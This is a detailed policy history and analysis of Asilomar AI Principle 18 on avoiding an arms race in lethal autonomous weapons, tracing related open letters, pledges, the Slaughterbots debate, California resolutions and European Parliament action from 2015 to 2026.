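# Asilomar AI Principle 18: Avoiding an Arms Race in Lethal Autonomous Weapons

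## Writing the principle, 2015 to 2017

Principle 18 of the Asilomar AI Principles reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." AI researchers, company executives and scholars from other fields adopted it in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, as part of a list of 23 principles on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the conference and keeps the list online as *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The list has no legal force, and anyone may sign it.

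A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets, including people, without further human intervention. This definition includes a drone that searches an area and attacks anyone who matches a stored description, but not one whose pilot picks each target. Governments dispute how to define these weapons. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other's build-up.

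The main international forum for these weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty open to states since 1981. States can add binding agreements, called protocols, that each cover one kind of weapon. Fortune (2017) lists blinding lasers and mines among the weapons that the convention and parallel treaties restrict. The parties to the CCW, now 128, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

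Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and four others started FLI in 2014, the year those talks began. One of the four, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also supplied early funding. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces his worry about technology outpacing wisdom to age fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race.

### The open letter of July 2015

FLI's public work on autonomous weapons began with an open letter. Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that FLI had helped to organise the letter, and that Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The copy kept by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, has the same date. FLI's own page, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), is dated 9 February 2016, but a note there confirms the July announcement.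 According to Communications of the ACM (2015), Walsh wanted to "help move the UN talks along" after a CCW meeting that April.

The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The definition covered armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signatories argued that a global arms race would be almost certain if one major military power went ahead with such weapons. They called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no expensive or rare materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

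The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the side that owns the machines, but argued that this would make going to war easier. They also had a professional motive, since AI weapons might provoke a public backlash against the whole field. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

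The best part of this argument is the inference that the weapons will spread because they are cheap. Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because their materials are scarce, and no equivalent obstacle exists here. But low cost also makes a ban harder to enforce, since a state or an armed group could build the weapons without a large, visible industry. An article in The Conversation (2015), published alongside the letter, gave a partial answer. It argued that anyone who wanted the weapons despite a ban would have to develop them, having nowhere to buy them, and that regular armed forces could still use defensive technology against them. On this view, a ban is worth having even if some people break it. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, argued in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* for regulating the weapons and investing seriously in arms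 control, at home and abroad, instead of a ban.

The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording would allow defensive systems, as well as weapons under meaningful human control. That standard has no agreed definition, but it requires a human to exercise real judgment over each use of force.

Communications of the ACM reported on 27 July 2015 that more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter. Two days later, Tegmark counted more than 1,700, along with over 11,000 other people. A later, undated count on Stop Killer Robots' copy of the letter gives 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 (about 15%) worked in AI or robotics. In May 2026, FLI's page showed 34,378 signatories.

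### How FLI made the list

Eighteen months later, the subject came up again as one of many. By then the US government, Stanford University, the engineering association IEEE and dozens of other organizations had published their own recommendations on AI. FLI wanted to know what, if anything, the people it was inviting to Asilomar agreed on. Lucas Perry, an FLI staff member, read all the documents the team had found and extracted the opinions in them. The team then grouped similar opinions, removed repetitions and condensed the rest into short principles. It also added some views that influential people had expressed in talks but never published. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he signed because the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of the earlier proposals.

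A month before the conference, FLI sent the list to the participants and asked for corrections and new ideas. Their replies led to a heavily revised list, which the organisers took to Asilomar.

At the conference, held from 5 to 8 January 2017, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the groups proposed several new principles, improved existing ones and sometimes produced rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support. Tegmark recalls that some principles had more than 97% support, and that the threshold removed some popular ones at the last minute, including some of his own favourites. A sign-up sheet for the final list went round the auditorium.

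One participant was amused to watch brilliant people argue over the principles, most of which his *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) called "generic platitudes". Some people rolled their eyes at the project, others became very emotional, and he heard that a few tables nearly came to blows.

Neither FLI's account nor Tegmark's contains an earlier draft of Principle 18 or its individual vote count. They show only that at least 90% of attendees approved the final wording, not whether any group proposed a version with a ban or whether such a version was voted down. The procedure favoured mild wording, because slightly more than a tenth of the attendees could block any text. A call for a ban would have needed support from nearly everyone in a room that included campaigners, staff of large technology companies and the director of a US intelligence research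 agency. That may explain why the principle is so thin, but this is a guess.

Who attended matters more for this principle than for most. FLI's profile of the *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its conferences as "invite-only". The participant list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes people who worked on autonomous weapons, among them Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and the researchers Heather Roff and Peter Asaro. But Slate Star Codex noted that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. The post raised this as an obstacle to heading off a race towards superintelligence, and it applies at least as much to weapons. Ninety percent agreement is high, but here it was agreement among people who mostly lived on one side of the rivalry. *Getting democracy wrong*, a later academic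 critique, places the Asilomar list among "industry-driven" principles and singles it out for its many wealthy and powerful signatories.

FLI's page for the principles gives 11 August 2017 as the publication date, which again is too late, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) had already reported more than 1,500 signatures on 31 January. An undated count lower on FLI's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, and in April 2026 the total at the top was 5,720. These signatures are for the whole list, so they do not measure support for Principle 18 alone. The April 2026 total is about a sixth of the number collected by the 2015 letter, which explicitly demanded a ban.

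### What the words commit anyone to

The letter defined autonomous weapons, made a forecast, and asked for a ban. Principle 18 repeats the warning about an arms race but does not call for a ban. It is ten words long, and each part leaves something unspecified.

Principle 18 is worded against an arms race between rivals, not against the weapons themselves. A state that builds thousands of autonomous weapons while its rivals build none has not clearly breached the principle, because no race exists yet. Nor has a state that gives such weapons only to its own police. The wording does not cover domestic policing, which Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who took part in the conference, named as one of her fears when FLI asked her about the principle.

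The phrase "in lethal autonomous weapons" limits the principle to weapons that kill. It excludes cyberweapons, surveillance systems and software that recommends targets to a human officer. The list does not define "autonomous". The principle is broader than the letter in one respect, because it omits the word "offensive" and so also covers a race in defensive systems that kill without human intervention.

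The "should" in Principle 18 expresses a recommendation. The drafters used the stronger word "must" in three other principles. It appears in Principle 13, on liberty and privacy, as "must not", and in Principles 21 and 22, on catastrophic risks and self-improving AI.

The phrase "be avoided" does not specify who should avoid an arms race, so governments, generals, arms manufacturers and AI researchers can all agree with the sentence without it requiring them to do or stop doing anything in particular. The verb also suits a race that has not begun, and the sentence contains no advice on how to slow or end one already under way.

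Tegmark proposed testing whether a principle has "real teeth" by stating its negation and seeing whether anyone holds that view. For example, "Superintelligence is impossible!" contradicts Principle 19, and many people believed it. Principle 18 does less well. A strategist who says a country must enter the race and win it contradicts the principle. But a general who wants autonomous weapons because they spare soldiers' lives can sign it, and so can a minister who orders them purely as a deterrent and hopes nobody else will follow.

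Readers often confuse Principle 18 with Principle 5, partly because Principle 18's heading, "AI Arms Race", is broader than its text. Principle 5, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses the risk that competing developers will skip safety work to finish first. A Future of Life Institute article on Principle 5 discusses how companies and research teams in different countries could develop safety standards together without giving away trade secrets. Unlike Principle 18, Principle 5 specifies an actor (teams developing AI), an action (cooperation) and a standard for judging the result, so a laboratory can check whether it complies. However, two companies could follow Principle 5 while each sold well-tested autonomous weapons to a different army.

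Principle 16, which begins "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", comes closer to the letter's "meaningful human control". But a commander who deliberately lets a machine select its own targets has made the choice of "whether" to delegate that the principle reserves for humans. Asked about this principle, Lin said that he would not demand meaningful human control over everything and that the answer depends on the kind of decision. So even together, Principles 16 and 18 do not amount to the prohibition that the letter's signatories requested in 2015.

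Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had signed the 2015 letter, welcomed Principle 18 but wanted the list to include transparency too. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he pointed out that AI was becoming a tool of economic and political as well as military competition. He also objected that, without transparency about AI systems, the public must trust "technology elites" to settle the ambiguities in the principles.

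### What the signatories said about it

On 9 March 2017, FLI published *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), an article on Principle 18 in a weekly series about the Asilomar principles. It includes comments from researchers who had been at Asilomar and a footnote distinguishing Principle 18 from Principle 5.

Walsh supported the principle and considered it overdue. He thought militaries were already racing, and that the first weapons they fielded would run on "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. He expected these weapons to destabilise the world order and to fall into the hands of despots and terrorists. He told Conn (2017), in *Toby Walsh Interview*, that the list as a whole was not perfect and perhaps had too many principles. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said that the 2015 letter, which he had signed, "says it all". For both men the principle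 was shorthand for a position they had already taken, which a reader who has not seen the letter cannot work out from the principle's ten words.

Bart Selman of Cornell, who had helped to organise the conference, agreed that a race should be avoided but said that whether it can be is "a much harder question". He thought the principle was valuable mainly for the discussion it might start. Countries could weigh the risks of a race, as they had with atomic and biological weapons, and might agree that they should limit it.

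The sharpest criticism came from Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He hoped "fervently" that no race would occur, but the principle bothered him because "it doesn't seem to have any operational form". He argued that a race takes at least two parties, which makes it hard to assign fault. Each side can blame the other, deny that it is racing, and keep making its weapons "more accurate" while telling the other to relax. "So what force does the principle have?" he asked. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he was "a little bit torn" over the wording of many of the principles but had signed because the spirit of the list was right.

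### Weld's objection as a game

A small game makes the objection more precise. The game and its numbers were made up for this report as an illustration, and neither Weld nor FLI used them. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to arm with autonomous weapons or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

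| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments could sincerely endorse Principle 18, since each prefers mutual restraint to a race, and still arm. Each could also truthfully say that it would have been worse off holding back while the other armed, which is the finger-pointing that Weld predicted.

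A large enough penalty changes the result. If *p* is the expected penalty for arming (the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction), arming alone now yields 4 − *p*, against 3 for restraint, and arming against an armed rival yields 2 − *p*, against 1. Restraint is better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the sanction has to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 4.

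Principle 18 provides for neither inspectors nor sanctions, and Weld's remark about accuracy shows how hard both would be to establish. If nobody can tell an improvement to an existing weapon from a step in an arms race, the chance of detection falls towards zero and no realistic sanction is heavy enough to deter arming. A workable penalty therefore needs a definition of what counts as arming, which the principle also lacks.

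If the payoff for arming alone is 2.5 instead of the table's 4, with no penalty and everything else unchanged, mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable. A state does better by restraining if its rival restrains (3 against 2.5) and by arming if its rival arms (2 against 1). Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 1 + 2*q* to A and arming is worth 2 + 0.5*q*, so A should restrain only if *q* is above two thirds.

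A shared declaration could help in this second game, because it might raise each side's confidence above that level. Selman's hope for a discussion between countries makes most sense here. The 2015 letter also gives a reason to believe the lower number, which is that the state that armed first has helped create a threat to itself if mass-produced weapons end up with terrorists. Much of the disagreement about what a bare principle can do is therefore about whether governments see themselves as being in the first game or the second.

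Even in the second game, a state that intends to arm still gains if its rival holds back (2.5 against 2), so it too has a reason to sign the declaration, and a careful rival will discount its signature. The people who signed at Asilomar were mostly researchers and executives, and a government could learn little from their promises about another government's plans. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Conn that she worried about how anyone would avoid a race and assumed that it would take international treaties, which FLI later demanded.

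## From a principle to a call for a ban, 2017 to 2020

Over the next three years, FLI and its allies in the campaign against autonomous weapons made specific requests of particular governments, companies and researchers. Principle 18 contains no such requests. The campaigners kept its warning about an arms race but seldom mentioned Asilomar.

### The founders' letter of August 2017

On 20 August 2017, founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries published an open letter to the parties to the CCW. The signatories included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind. A press release reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) gives the number of founders as 116, but FLI's copy of the letter has 110 signatures.

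FLI published the letter but did not organise it. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), an article for FLI, credits Toby Walsh with organising and announcing the letter. The press release from Walsh's university calls him "a key organiser", so others may have helped.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders urged the states in the Group of Governmental Experts to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and asked them to protect civilians from misuse of the weapons. The CCW's parties had agreed in December 2016 to set up the group for formal talks on these weapons. Its first meeting was due to open on 21 August but was postponed to November because a few states had not paid their contributions.

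Unlike Principle 18, this request has an addressee and a venue. However, it does not specify the means, and the letter neither uses the word "ban" nor mentions Asilomar. The demand for a ban appears in the press release, and Fortune called the letter "more circumspect".

Walsh did want a ban, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* he compared it to the existing bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first founder to sign, said in the same article that he had not found any feature that both turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and is easy for a third party to audit. This difficulty supports Weld's objection that it is hard to say who is racing. Gariepy suggested fail-safes for tracing who had authorised an attack.

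### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell recalls addressing a CCW meeting in 2015. He appealed to national self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would sway the governments that mattered. He argued that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. Since the quadcopters would not need human operators, one person could launch a million of them from a shipping container. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the American and British delegates did not.

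Russell decided that slides were not enough, so he and the effects company Space Digital made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from FLI. In it, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that finds and kills chosen people. Unidentified attackers then use such drones against university students and members of the US Congress. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act.

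*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during the Group's first meeting. The campaigners wanted the governments there to agree on a ban. Their film deals less with an arms race than with the result the 2015 letter predicted, that cheap weapons would spread to anyone who wanted them. Cussins's announcement mentions neither an arms race nor Asilomar. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Earlier that year, however, a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone whose current version is the size of a dinner plate.

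Paul Scharre made a more careful criticism. He had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomous weapons, and had since moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for IEEE Spectrum, he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the drones were technically feasible. His objection was to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

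- Governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The US government was already developing ways to jam, shoot down and hack small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would not prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

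Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published a point-by-point reply in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They considered Scharre's doubts about a ban inconsistent with the historical record, and called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". Tegmark had given Cussins the main historical example two months earlier, saying that the treaty against biological weapons, despite some cheating, had created such a stigma that almost no bioterror attacks occur.

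Scharre (2018) replied in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, an article carried by CNAS, that armed groups had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and an oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks, but not mass destruction. He attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about politics and institutions.

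In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, FLI estimated that mass production could bring the price of such a drone down to $100. If half the drones succeed, each death costs $200, which FLI doubled to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million. If defences stopped all but one drone in twenty, the cost would rise to $400 million, which a state could still afford but a terrorist group almost certainly could not. Scharre's defences would therefore be much more useful against the film's anonymous terrorists than against a government.

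A commenter on the post, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, added that drones at that price fly only about 100 metres and that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles. FLI replied that this analysis assumed little improvement in attack capabilities, and that the greater danger came from small states that might build or buy the weapons.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, took a third position in Lawfare, where he feared that the slaughterbots were coming and urged governments to fund research on defences immediately. Later wars have provided some evidence for both sides. In *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Choussat (2026) writes that only a small share of today's drones get past countermeasures, but argues that indiscriminate killing would need less autonomy than precise battlefield use.

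### The pledge of July 2018

The next document was an FLI pledge, which Tegmark announced on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Fortune (2018) names FLI as the organiser, and Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* credits Walsh as co-organiser. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. In August 2026, FLI's page showed 5,218 signatures.

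In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signatories called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Because such laws did not yet exist, they promised not to develop, make, trade or use the weapons themselves, and not to support anyone else who did. They also invited companies, leaders and other individuals to join them.

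The risk of an arms race is central to the reasoning of the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. The pledge warns that a single group acting alone could start a race that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage, and it calls for stigmatising and preventing one. It does not cite the Asilomar principles, although FLI organised both documents and some of the same people, including Hassabis and Russell, signed both.

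The pledge gives its signatories the operational commitment that Weld found lacking in Principle 18. An engineer who signs it and then joins a project to build such a weapon has broken it. The word "support" is vaguer, and signatories could disagree about whether it covers selling image-recognition software to an army that might put it in a drone. The pledge also has no inspectors. Its main weakness as a way to slow an arms race is that it binds only the suppliers and researchers who volunteer, and a government can hire others.

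In an early 2020 podcast by the Future of Life Institute, Scharre questioned whether there was a race to stop, saying that if one existed it was "a very strange one because no one is building the weapons". He made an exception for a few systems, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s. He said that political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for military spending above the normal level of modernisation, and that spending on autonomous weapons was small. He agreed that a race in these weapons would be harmful, but he thought the reasons were not obvious to everyone and asked campaigners to give them, which Principle 18 does not do. A race might waste money, for example, or leave the world with weapons that make war more likely or more destructive.

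### California's resolutions

The campaign documents did not mention Principle 18, but California's legislature endorsed the whole Asilomar list in 2018, in an effort led by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and the Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous. ACR 215 is a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and does not create law.

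California legislators introduced a second resolution, *ACR 96*, on 13 June 2023. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. Its recorded history ends nine days later with a referral to the Senate's judiciary committee, so on that record only the Assembly adopted it. An Assembly committee analysis calls it "virtually identical" to the 2018 measure.

The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), as published by LegiScan, reproduces all 23 principles, including Principle 18. But its operative clause supports the list only as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and contains no separate demand about weapons. The resolution gives the number of signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. FLI's page showed the same total in April 2026, so the list seems to have stopped gaining signatures.

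### FLI's position paper of June 2020

FLI set out its policy on 5 June 2020. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) defines the weapons as systems that "identify, select, and engage targets without meaningful human control". It excludes weapons that keep a human in control of the decision to attack, and missile defences, because their targets are not human.

Jones cites the Asilomar Principles as the start of progress on AI ethics, followed by lists from IEEE and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He refers to the Asilomar list as a whole and does not quote Principle 18, even though his subject is an arms race in autonomous weapons. He welcomes such principles as a first step but calls them "insufficient in their robustness and capacity to adequately govern artificial intelligence". FLI had thus concluded, three years after Asilomar, that its own best-known list was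 not enough to govern AI.

Several dangers led Jones to this view. Developers cannot assemble training data that captures the confusion of war. When opposing weapons meet, each side has a reason to make its weapons unpredictable to the other, and the machines may escalate a fight faster than people can intervene. Cheap weapons could also spread to police forces and terrorists.

Jones says the best outcome is a legally binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons and includes enough of the leading AI countries. He would like an enforcement mechanism but does not insist on one, because he thinks the Biological Weapons Convention has done more good than harm without one. In terms of the earlier game, FLI was counting on stigma to provide much of the penalty for arming.

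Jones doubted that the CCW would produce such a treaty. After six years of discussion, the parties had got little further than guiding principles, partly because new law required unanimity. He still saw some value in the meetings but expected "incremental progress at best". He therefore listed steps between a ban and no rules at all:

- national laws, or agreements in other international forums, on how much human control a weapon requires
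- an agreement on how existing law limits autonomy, modelled on the Montreux process, in which states clarified the law on private military companies
- reviews of new weapons
- political declarations

Jones hoped that such measures would preserve human control in the short term and build support for a ban. Some of them could instead reduce the pressure for a ban, since a government that has signed a political declaration can say it has already acted.

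At a meeting at Tegmark's house in late 2019, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, to rule out small anti-personnel drones. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Russell thought such a deal better than nothing, because it could prevent swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction while letting major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. But he feared that it would lead people to accept machines deciding whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit.

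### Autonomous weapons as an early test

Jones's central argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. If states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, he argues, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless, winner-take-all race towards AGI. FLI developed the argument in its Effective Altruism Forum post, which lists seven parallels:

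- Races are natural and dangerous in both fields.
- Military involvement is certain with autonomous weapons and possible with AGI.
- National governments are certain to be involved with the weapons and likely to be with AGI.
- Secrecy and hazardous information are likely in both.
- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility.
- Both may behave unpredictably or escape control.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

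FLI also thought the weapons were the easier case. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few strong interest groups were pushing for them. Bodies such as the OECD tend to leave out military matters, so their agreements give rival armed forces no practice in cooperating.

The parallels show that the two problems are alike, but Jones's conclusion also requires that the weapons be easier to control than AGI. Otherwise, failure to control them is not strong evidence about AGI. As an illustration, suppose an observer sees a 30% chance that governments are capable of limiting dangerous AI, and that incapable governments would still manage a weapons treaty 10% of the time. If the weapons are an easy case, in which capable governments would succeed 95% of the time, a failure should cut the observer's 30% to about 2%. If they are a hard case, in which capable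 governments would succeed only half the time, the same failure should cut it to about 19%, which is discouraging but far from "nearly impossible".

Autonomous weapons may be harder to control by agreement than AGI. According to FLI itself, almost any state could build them cheaply, and Gariepy could not identify a feature that inspectors might check. Training the most capable AI systems takes large data centres and specialised chips, which few organisations can afford and which are harder to hide. An agreement on AGI might therefore need fewer parties, and cheating might be easier to detect.

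But a country that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance has more to gain by cheating than one that wants better drones. In its forum post, FLI proposed starting with a prohibition on weapons that offer major powers little military advantage, and regulating others, much like the two-tier approach it later took. That is a sensible start, but success would be little evidence that states would give up something they badly want.

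The commenter on FLI's post also objected that defence companies could become a strong lobby, and that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The commenter suggested that civilian AI or supercomputing might be easier subjects for a first agreement. FLI answered that these subjects had little political support, and that the point was to show that states could agree on something that matters to their militaries. The commenter also argued that a ban would deprive the world of practice it needs in developing AI safely. FLI replied that armed forces could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems.

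Scharre accepted a weaker form of the argument. He said on FLI's podcast that the stakes of autonomous weapons "are certainly not existential", but that agreeing on almost any limits would build relationships and habits that could help with later AI agreements. This version does not depend on the weapons being an easy case.

A bad treaty could also do harm. If major powers signed a ban and openly ignored it, or stayed out and lost nothing, governments might conclude that limits on AI are meaningless, and an AGI treaty would become harder to negotiate. FLI's best answer is again the Biological Weapons Convention, which it considers a success despite violations. But the comparison is limited because, by Russell's account, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, after becoming convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. No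 major military power had reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons by 2020.

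## Use in European policy, 2018 to 2026

European politicians took up the campaign's letters two years before FLI published a policy of its own. On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, reported for FLI that 82% of the members had voted in favour. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), records 566 votes in favour, 47 against and 73 abstentions, so support was 82% only if abstentions are counted in the total, and 92% if they are excluded.

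Parliament wanted EU governments to agree on a common position before the CCW's annual meeting that November. It wanted the position to ensure meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Parliament also urged governments to work towards negotiations on a binding prohibition. Neither request had legal force, because the governments control the EU's foreign and defence policy.

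### The letters and the resolution

The preamble to the European Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons cites three of the campaign's documents: the 2015 letter, the founders' letter of 2017 and the 2018 pledge, which 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals had signed by then. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell leads, reproduces the passage. Parliament also repeated the founders' request that governments "prevent an arms race in these weapons".

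The Asilomar Principles do not appear in the passages that Conn and CHAI quote, in the official summary, or elsewhere in Conn's article for FLI. On this evidence, Parliament used the campaign's letters, but not Principle 18, to argue against an arms race.

The Greens had started the process with a motion of their own, which does not cite Asilomar. In *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018) warned that autonomous weapons could speed up warfare and set off an unprecedented arms race. They wanted to prevent the research, development and production of these weapons.

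The European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, submitted a rival motion on the same day. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) cited no open letters and did not ask for a ban. It counted a lethal weapon as autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to be able to change its own logic, disregard its original task and alter its rules of engagement, a definition that would exclude the armed quadcopter of the 2015 letter.

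Gahler and colleagues also warned that Europe could lose its technological edge if it imposed too many restrictions on itself and other powers ignored similar rules. This corresponds to the outcome in the game set out earlier where one state restrains itself and its rival arms. The warning is a serious objection to unilateral restraint, but a weaker one to a treaty that also binds rivals.

The Greens and the EPP then proposed a compromise with four other groups. The Greens got the demand for a binding prohibition and a warning of an "unprecedented and uncontrolled arms race" (quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, 2018). The EPP got a statement that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons. The compromise's definition of these weapons was much wider than the EPP's because it included missiles capable of selective targeting.

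Walsh was pleased to see "politicians listening to scientists and engineers". The drafters knew the letters and thought them worth quoting, but the citations are not evidence that the letters changed anyone's vote. Members had already voted 534 to 49 in February 2014 for a resolution that sought a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, 17 months before FLI's first letter on the subject and almost three years before Asilomar. The two votes are so similar that the campaign between them probably did more to supply arguments than to change members' minds.

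Parliament also had other sources. The University of Pretoria's *UP law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) names research by Christof Heyns, a law professor there, as one of the main sources. Heyns had reported to the UN on lethal autonomous weapons in April 2013, before FLI existed. The Greens' motion also draws on statements from the Red Cross and an opinion from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which advises on legislation.

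The founders' letter also reached the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Gouttefarde, 2019), a motion to the Council's parliamentary assembly, quoted the letter's appeal against an arms race. The motion committed only the members who signed it.

Parliament's most practical demand, set out in the Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), was that the planned European Defence Fund not pay for research on lethal autonomous weapons. Parliament had taken a similar position on an earlier defence programme in March 2018, four months before FLI's pledge. The 2021 regulation that created the fund bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of human targets, although the fund may pay for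 defences against them. Unlike Principle 18, this rule gives officials grounds to reject a funding application.

### Asilomar in the EU's ethics advice

On 9 March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission, adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. The statement called FLI's work "one of the leading initiatives" for responsible AI and named the Asilomar Principles as its culmination. The panel noted that the signatories were predominantly scientists, AI researchers and people from industry.

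The panel dealt with autonomous weapons separately, without quoting Principle 18 or discussing an arms race. Its argument began with human dignity and moral responsibility. It reasoned that only a person can be morally responsible, so people must keep control of decisions about other people. It saw broad agreement that meaningful human control was essential and wanted attention to turn to what that phrase means in practice. The panel's argument would apply even if only one country had autonomous weapons, a case Principle 18 does not clearly cover.

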